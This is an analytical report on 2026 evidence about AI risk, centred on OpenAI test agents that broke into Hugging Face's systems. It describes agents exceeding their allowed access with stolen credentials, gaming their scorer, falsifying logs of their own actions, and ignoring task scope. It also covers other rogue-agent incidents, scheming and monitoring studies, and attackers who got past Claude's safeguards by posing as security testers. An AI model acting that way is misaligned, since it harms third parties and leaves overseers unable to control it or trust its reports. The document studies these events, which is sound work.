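OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers to the test, but METR thinks most of the agents were looking for information about the scoring program. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. So they looked for a way to learn more about the program, which they hoped to find in files on Hugging Face.

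METR used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was growing fastest. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. These counts are rough because the motives overlapped and METR had no time to check the classifications closely. OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

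METR found that many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One acknowledged this and went on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings make it hard to believe what Fortune (2026) had suggested earlier, in late July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

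A few agents showed something like scruples. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked on the message board for permission to use a hacked account to email a dataset's owner, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

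No agent alerted a human. In its search, METR found only three to six that considered doing so. One noticed exposed credentials but reasoned that reporting them was not its task.

The agents did try to deceive the scorer. At least 20% of those in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% managed to fake parts of it. All the fakes METR found were small tests. The agents seldom wrote about hiding from people, although some wrote harmless-looking descriptions for malicious changes at Hugging Face.

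These findings about motive are less certain than the headcounts. METR could trace messages on the board to the agents that wrote them, but it could not question the main model, and OpenAI chose the dates under investigation. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the reading. METR noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. METR found errors in its work but no lies, though it could not rule them out.

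### How long it went unnoticed

The behaviour began two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet. Four days later, another agent left a note asking others to upload a file it needed. By 26 May, agents were sharing information this way and some had got online. A team at OpenAI saw some of this at about the time it happened.

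On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents sent so much traffic to the shared service that it failed. OpenAI then discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and replaced it with a fresh copy. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the following evening agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

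OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a separate problem: agents had gained high-level access to parts of the company's own research systems. While investigating this, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials on the list because of the break-in, a detail Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. That was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's production systems.

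OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but later found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Pauses in other training followed.

### Other cases in 2026

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its scale was unusual, but METR had already documented dozens of incidents of unauthorised action by agents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

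Some incidents happened because a test that should have been closed was connected to the internet. Between April and July, Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations this way. In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies by guessing passwords and using exposed credentials. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists both cases. The methods were basic and did not require agents to conspire.

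OpenAI's agents entered four Australian government websites. One was a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June, a research agent got past the portal's controls and read non-public files, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that no patient records were found among them. OpenAI apologised in September.

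In India, AI agents read personal data. On 15 October, the national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, announced that several AI companies had told it that agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan, in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent*, reports that the agents read business records and confidential material, using credentials that the organisations had left exposed. CERT-In did not name the companies, but an unnamed official said in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited. CERT-In also described criminals who had deliberately used AI agents against Indian firms. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* rightly warns against treating these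 attacks and the testing incidents as a single story about rogue AI.

None of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusions, and neither had the three that Claude entered, as *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* points out. The public therefore depends on AI companies to search their own records and publish what they find. The known cases are a minimum, and a company that has disclosed few cases may have searched less carefully.

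On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Submitting the form was much less serious than the Hugging Face incident, but it is unusually clear evidence of disobedience because a person had forbidden that exact action.

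Later that month, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately provoked this kind of behaviour and lost control of the experiment. It asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian retelling of a BleepingComputer report, says that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the mathematics test, for administrator credentials and private records. Some posed as members of its staff. Epoch AI set up a decoy and a channel through which the agents could write to its employees, and in three hours it received 36,411 requests and 487 messages. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs said that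 the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

By November, there were also complaints about products in everyday use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that Meta's agent, Muse, read an employee's private messages on Signal and reminded them to answer one. The employee did not recall giving it access. Reuters had seen more than 24 internal posts about unprompted actions by Muse. Meta called the incidents isolated and blamed several on hallucination, meaning that the model had made things up.

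The same article reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to open email, calendars and other accounts at the security company NewCore, but every attempt failed. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. NewCore works on security for AI agents, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such cases.

OpenAI reported another near miss on 18 November. After its working memory was reset, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour was caused by training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

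### What controlled tests add

We can learn little from incidents about how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many similar runs passed without trouble. Tests can supply that number. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most about one run in six included such an action. The agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Stokel-Walker reported in August, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, that some of their actions took place online.

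In September, the institute published results from a simulation that put no real systems at risk. Agents could attack targets outside their assignment by tampering with software those targets relied on, though nobody had asked them to. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the figures are weak evidence of how the product customers use would behave. They also count only completed attacks, so Astra's higher figure could reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness.

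A March 2026 study, *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, is more reassuring. Hopman and colleagues tested whether agents would scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that the people in charge do not share. They put agents in realistic work settings with opportunities to protect themselves, gain resources or keep their goals from being changed, and varied the incentives. The agents seldom schemed, even when the incentives were strong. Instructions written to encourage scheming could produce a lot of it, but the behaviour was fragile. In one case, removing a single tool cut the rate from 59% to 3%.

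This is consistent with the Hugging Face incident. The agents were trying to pass a test, and constantly said so in their reasoning, rather than hiding a long-term plan of their own. An agent can therefore do serious harm without scheming in Hopman's sense, so a low scheming rate is only partly reassuring.

Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote that they were probably being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this belief made covert action less common. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

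Those models are now old. The agents of July 2026 knew they were taking a test and had even read the paper about it, but they still behaved badly. They were trying to satisfy an imagined scorer whose score would not depend on what happened to Hugging Face.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Almost everything known about the agents' motives comes from their chains of thought, the text that a model writes for itself while working through a problem. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR is not sure why. One possibility is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so its models have had little reason to learn to make their reasoning look good.

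The reasoning was frank but hard to follow. It was full of abbreviations and private names, and METR marked several passages whose meaning it could only guess. OpenAI now plans to rely more on monitoring such reasoning for signs of trouble, but when it launched Astra, it acknowledged that the new model was much harder for people to monitor. If an incident like the one in July happened with a less readable model, investigators could still count the servers it entered, but they would find it harder to tell whether it had meant to deceive them.

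### Negligence, diligence or loss of control?

The case for negligence is strong. OpenAI turned off safeguards, tested models trained to be persistent, gave some of them tasks they could not complete, and restarted the tests days after finding that agents had taken over a shared service. California, one of a dozen states suing the company, cited the incident in a complaint of 17 November that demands civil penalties. The state's justice department told the Daily Caller News Foundation that OpenAI had "disregarded public safety". Preliminary follow-up experiments by OpenAI also suggest that the test conditions were a major cause. When the company gave the models the instructions and software used in its products, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

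Negligence allowed the agents to get out, but OpenAI has traced their attempts to do so partly to training. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to reach it and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the website did not allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time directly. Both earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. This kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run for the main model in the attack.

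The agents can therefore look like overzealous test-takers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Failure at the assigned task also mattered a lot. According to OpenAI's figures, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But some of these agents took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help other agents. An agent devoted only to its own task would not have done this. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate in certain settings, which may explain the behavior. Whatever the cause, the agents were now working partly for a group that nobody had created on purpose, rather than only for the people who assigned the work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident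 and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put it more strongly. He told a conference in India in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and that OpenAI had lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. A United Nations scientific panel on AI defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to direct or constrain its agents for several days in July, and its first fix did not last, but it could stop them once it understood what was happening. Russell is right by the panel's definition, which requires only one of the three failures. The July case would not meet a stricter definition under which people must also be unable to recover control.

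The agents' behaviour is worrying even if OpenAI is to blame for it. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares an AI agent to a dog whose owner is responsible if it bites someone. OpenAI may have failed to contain its agents, but most people would still want to know why they behaved as they did.

### Which steps of the argument have evidence behind them?

The argument for loss of control needs four things to be true, and the events of 2026 support them to different degrees.

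| Premise | Evidence from 2026 | What no case has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training may give a system goals that nobody intended | OpenAI's training rewarded cheating and probing, and both grew more common | A lasting goal that reaches beyond the task or the test |
| Most goals make survival, resources and freedom from correction useful | Agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights to help with unrelated tasks | Survival as an aim in itself, or an organised effort to prevent a shutdown |
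| A capable system can act on this | About 700 agents broke into a company's production systems | A model living on outside its developer's control |
| People fail to notice, or fail to stop it, in time | OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, and victims in India noticed nothing | An agent that people found and could not stop |

The evidence is clearest for unintended goals. Omohundro imagined a chess robot that adds to its count of wins instead of playing chess. Some agents have since done much the same thing, giving up on a task and spending days trying to manipulate its scorer. It is not known whether such a goal would persist after the task ended.

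The agents also sought resources, as Omohundro predicted. In METR's sample of 100, 66 joined the attack partly to gain credentials or shared infrastructure in general, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This is close to a textbook instrumental goal, and it appeared in agents whose only assignment was to retrieve a flag.

The agents' behavior is evidence against a universal drive to survive. Several volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, and one received permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to delay because it was reluctant to lose the rest of its budget, but then reasoned that the benefit to the others outweighed its own chance of success. Agents also passed on notes before they ran out of time, which let the project continue after their runs ended. This is less reassuring about control, since a group can be harder to stop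 when its members are willing to sacrifice themselves.

No disclosed case involves a model that copied itself to outside computers and kept running there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could shut them down. But on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator rights.

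Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in a September essay that within 6 to 12 months a more capable AI swarm could take over the internet, using a persistent network of hijacked machines, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing on that scale has happened, and Amodei both sells frontier models and wants the industry to slow down, which may affect his forecast. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and US air traffic systems in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports more ordinary causes: a network capacity problem at Microsoft, a software bug at the bank and, for air traffic, the installation of a router.

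## How far do general AI systems help people do harm?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been told to attack it, but criminals and spies now give AI such orders, and they use it for much more than hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its Claude models to steal government records, run fake dating apps, monitor dissidents, write software for attack drones and draft proposals for research on dangerous viruses.

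### Why generality matters, and what uplift means

A general AI system can write programs, read research papers and hold a conversation, so it can help with many kinds of harm, whereas most dangerous tools serve one purpose. Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities. Developers cannot simply leave out the harmful skills, because most of them are also useful. For example, a company that tests the security of its own network needs the same skills as someone trying to break into it.

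General systems also replace scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a political campaign platform. Anthropic judges that a year earlier, a campaign against so many victims would have required many skilled operators.

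General AI systems can also help people do harm on a larger scale. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that promised users real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 Claude personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 users and handled roughly 2.36 million messages, or about 170,000 a day.

Uplift is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do with the other tools they have. People without AI still have search engines, textbooks and videos, so a fair test of uplift needs a comparison group that has them too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of novices. Of those with access to AI models, 68.8% grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of those with only the internet.

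Uplift includes help with things people could already do. Anthropic looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack, so a thief who could have broken in anyway, but now needs an hour instead of a week, has gained uplift. Outside an experiment, nobody can observe what the same thief would have done without AI, so estimates from real crimes rest on investigators' judgement.

### Espionage and theft with AI agents

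In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation as the first documented case of a large cyberattack carried out mostly without human involvement. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

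The human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected login credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. People returned for a few decisions, such as whether to begin an intrusion or which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person needed two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the next step. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

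The operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small technical jobs, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Most of their hacking tools were standard programs that anyone can download, and their own contribution was the software that let Claude direct those tools. Others could therefore copy the method fairly easily.

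Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check everything it claimed. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The 80–90% figure is the share of the labour that the group automated, not its success rate.

By September 2026, according to Anthropic, every class of attacker it investigated had adopted this way of working. One Russian-speaking group, whose methods match those of state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the group's malicious software, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

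Other attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects that several were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another break-in, they started with one stolen credential and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

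A third operation, run by Chinese speakers, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its agents searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one search turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates but not beginners, as one had already interned at a security company.

The damage in these cases is real, but it is harder to say how much of it AI caused. Anthropic picked its most notable cases and can see only what people do with Claude. Microsoft had described one of the Russian group's methods in July, which gives that case some outside support. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI for offensive tools such as malware.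 These users tried to do something harmful, but many of them may never have had a victim.

### What the strongest models can do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures what models can do when someone directs them to carry out a cyberattack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model can take over only by completing a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish the chain, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

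AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three. With so few attempts, that rise could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Models have also improved at shorter tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

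AISI's test networks were easier to attack than most real ones. They had no staff watching for intruders, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it is inside, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against good defences. In one respect the tests may understate what the models can do, because their results were still improving when they reached AISI's limit on computing.

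OpenAI tested Astra against tougher targets and rated it "critical" for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Under the company's rules, a model can also receive this rating by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and found and used two previously unknown flaws along the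 way. In expert-led assessments, it also found ways to take control of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

This is stronger evidence about well-protected software than AISI's, but it comes from the company that built the model. It also describes Astra with the special access OpenAI gives trusted defenders, rather than the product most customers use.

Test scores can also understate a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview scored similarly on many early tests because both were close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap between them.

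Most of the models in these tests are not the ones used in the known thefts. The attackers in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models. The test results therefore do not explain the damage so far, and what criminals could do with unrestricted use of the strongest models, which companies have so far limited, cannot be judged from that damage.

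### Biological weapons: a trial and two thresholds

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals, safety training and a laboratory, but no instructions.

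The trial randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet with AI models blocked. The main outcome was completing all three central tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. A difference of one person is too small to show that AI made things worse, but with only four successes in the AI group, these models did not turn most novices into competent virologists.

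Because so few people finished, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked.

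The models helped most with growing cells, where step-by-step instructions are especially useful. They helped less with tasks that required exact genetic sequences, which the models often got wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

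Anthropic's own judgements about its 2026 models are more worrying. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 concerns known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes it as significant help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon that could cause a catastrophe and then using it.
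- CB-2 concerns new weapons. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the policy used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

Anthropic calls the new wording of CB-2 a clarification, though it looks harder to meet than the old one. The company treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reached the same conclusion about both models but called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than before. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers with ample resources, so a model can be dangerous in expert hands while staying below the threshold.

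Outsiders can only partly check these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic depends on tests that take a lot of human work and that others cannot easily repeat. The last new automated CB-2 test that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

Hong's results and Anthropic's thresholds can both be right. The trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic says its models from that year were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but it no longer says this about its current models. A threshold is also partly a precaution. Anthropic may treat a model as dangerous because it cannot show that the model is safe, whereas Hong and colleagues counted what people achieved. And CB-2 is about experts, who already have the practical skills the novices lacked and are more likely to notice a wrong sequence.

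The type of test matters too. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. A written test like this can detect help with knowledge and planning, but a person could write an excellent plan and still fail in the laboratory. The institute listed no comparable trials at six other AI companies. Researchers would learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models, and with experts as well as novices, than from another written test.

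Anthropic's September report adds five biological cases from real use. All involved working scientists, and the company does not claim they meant harm. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The draft took about an hour. Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that researchers linked to certain states routinely get around its access controls, but says they are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

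### Can AI out-argue people?

People can spread propaganda and commit fraud without a laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any shift that would have happened anyway.

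The best human persuaders could win £1,000, and some had already come through a four-round persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. Of these debaters, 43 returned for a second experiment after about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them.

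| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Across both experiments, all 318 estimates of individual persuaders' ability fell below the average for AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

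The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. However, a real campaign has no reason to limit its AI this way.

In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The donations matter because giving money costs people something, unlike changing an answer on a scale.

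Still, these results do not show that AI could swing an election. The participants had agreed to take part, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A campaign would first have to get the attention of voters, who can ignore messages from strangers. Participants gave their second ratings straight after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh. They also heard only one side, whereas voters hear from rival campaigns. And the conversations were in text, so they lacked a canvasser's voice and presence, which may matter a lot on a doorstep.

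Text is still a realistic setting for some campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to talk with voters. Fraudsters may get people's attention more easily, because the users of the fake dating apps had come looking for someone to talk to.

### How safeguards work

The simplest safeguard is refusal. Developers train a model to turn down harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are phrasings that get the model to comply anyway. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusal alone is not enough because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least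 once, although real attempts are not independent.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse and can block them. They also search past activity for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can refuse more kinds of requests from users the company considers high-risk.

The strictest measure is to limit who can use a capability. OpenAI, for example, planned to extend access to Astra's restricted cyber functions beyond the first testers to defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

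Anthropic's biological cases show safeguards both working and failing. One researcher spent weeks asking Claude for help with experiments on bird flu. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In another case, a platform for scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's operator, who was back within days. Other attackers used stolen credentials, so their activity appeared to come from paying customers.

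A classifier is also less reliable when the same request could be innocent or dangerous. Anthropic's classifier did little to stop two researchers working on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. Research on a toxin can lead to a painkiller or a poison, and the text of a question often does not show which one the user wants. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

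OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of security teams. Such safeguards cannot be enforced on open-weight models, which people can run and alter on their own hardware. Nor do they restrain the company that controls the safeguards.

### Does AI favour attackers?

Defenders have to protect every way into a computer system because an attacker needs only one. AI seems to make this harder, because it can search for ways in at all hours and costs less than a team of hackers. The Russian group's self-repairing malware is the best evidence for this view. Defenders used to create more work for attackers each time they learned to recognise a malicious program. Anthropic argues that AI has now shifted that work onto defenders.

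But defenders have the same tools, and AISI says they have reported significant advances in using recent models to find flaws. OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 investigation. It also set up Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and other companies.

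Defenders have some advantages. They can examine their own source code before releasing a product, and one repair can protect everyone who installs it. Restricted access also lets them use the strongest models before most attackers can. AISI warns that the capabilities controlled today may spread, which would end this head start. The head start also does little good if organisations don't install the repairs.

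Many break-ins don't require an unknown flaw. Most of the intrusions by the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates began with credentials that had already been exposed or stolen. AISI therefore recommends familiar measures, such as regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logs. These may not stop Astra or Mythos at full strength, but they would make many of the attacks in Anthropic's report harder.

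On current evidence, AI clearly helps attackers against organisations with poor security. It is not yet known whether it gives them an advantage against well-defended ones. Published cases overrepresent successful attacks, because thefts are often reported but attacks prevented by fixing a flaw leave almost no trace.

In biology, physical bottlenecks slow attackers down. A person still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and most novices in Hong's trial failed even when given the first two. These requirements protect the public mainly against amateurs, because a state programme may already meet all three. Bottlenecks also slow defence. AI might help to design a vaccine quickly, but people still have to test, make and distribute it.

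Weapons builders face similar limits. A freelance team with ties to a Russian university used Claude to write software for drones that could pick out targets, including people, and detonate without a human deciding. The team tested parts of the software on real circuit boards. AI reduced the programming work, but someone still has to build, supply and launch the drones.

Fraud has fewer obstacles of this kind. The dating studio had to hire real people for video calls, which Claude could not make, but it needed only about one real profile for every three AI personas. Its users had no AI of their own to challenge what the personas told them. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and only someone who could see how the whole operation worked could recognize the deception.

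## Why would competition lead developers to take less care?

Safeguards take time and money. A company that would use them if it had the market to itself may decide that they would put it too far behind its rivals. If the rivals reason the same way, the result can be a race to the bottom, in which each company lowers its safety standards because the others might.

Competition can lead developers to take less care even if nobody wants that to happen. Researchers have built simple mathematical models to work out when it would, and have had people and AI systems play one of them as a game. The models leave out most of what real companies do, so we can't use them to estimate how large the danger is, but they are useful for finding out what it depends on.

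### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model that later work often starts from. (A journal version followed in 2016.) In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
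- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's system works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

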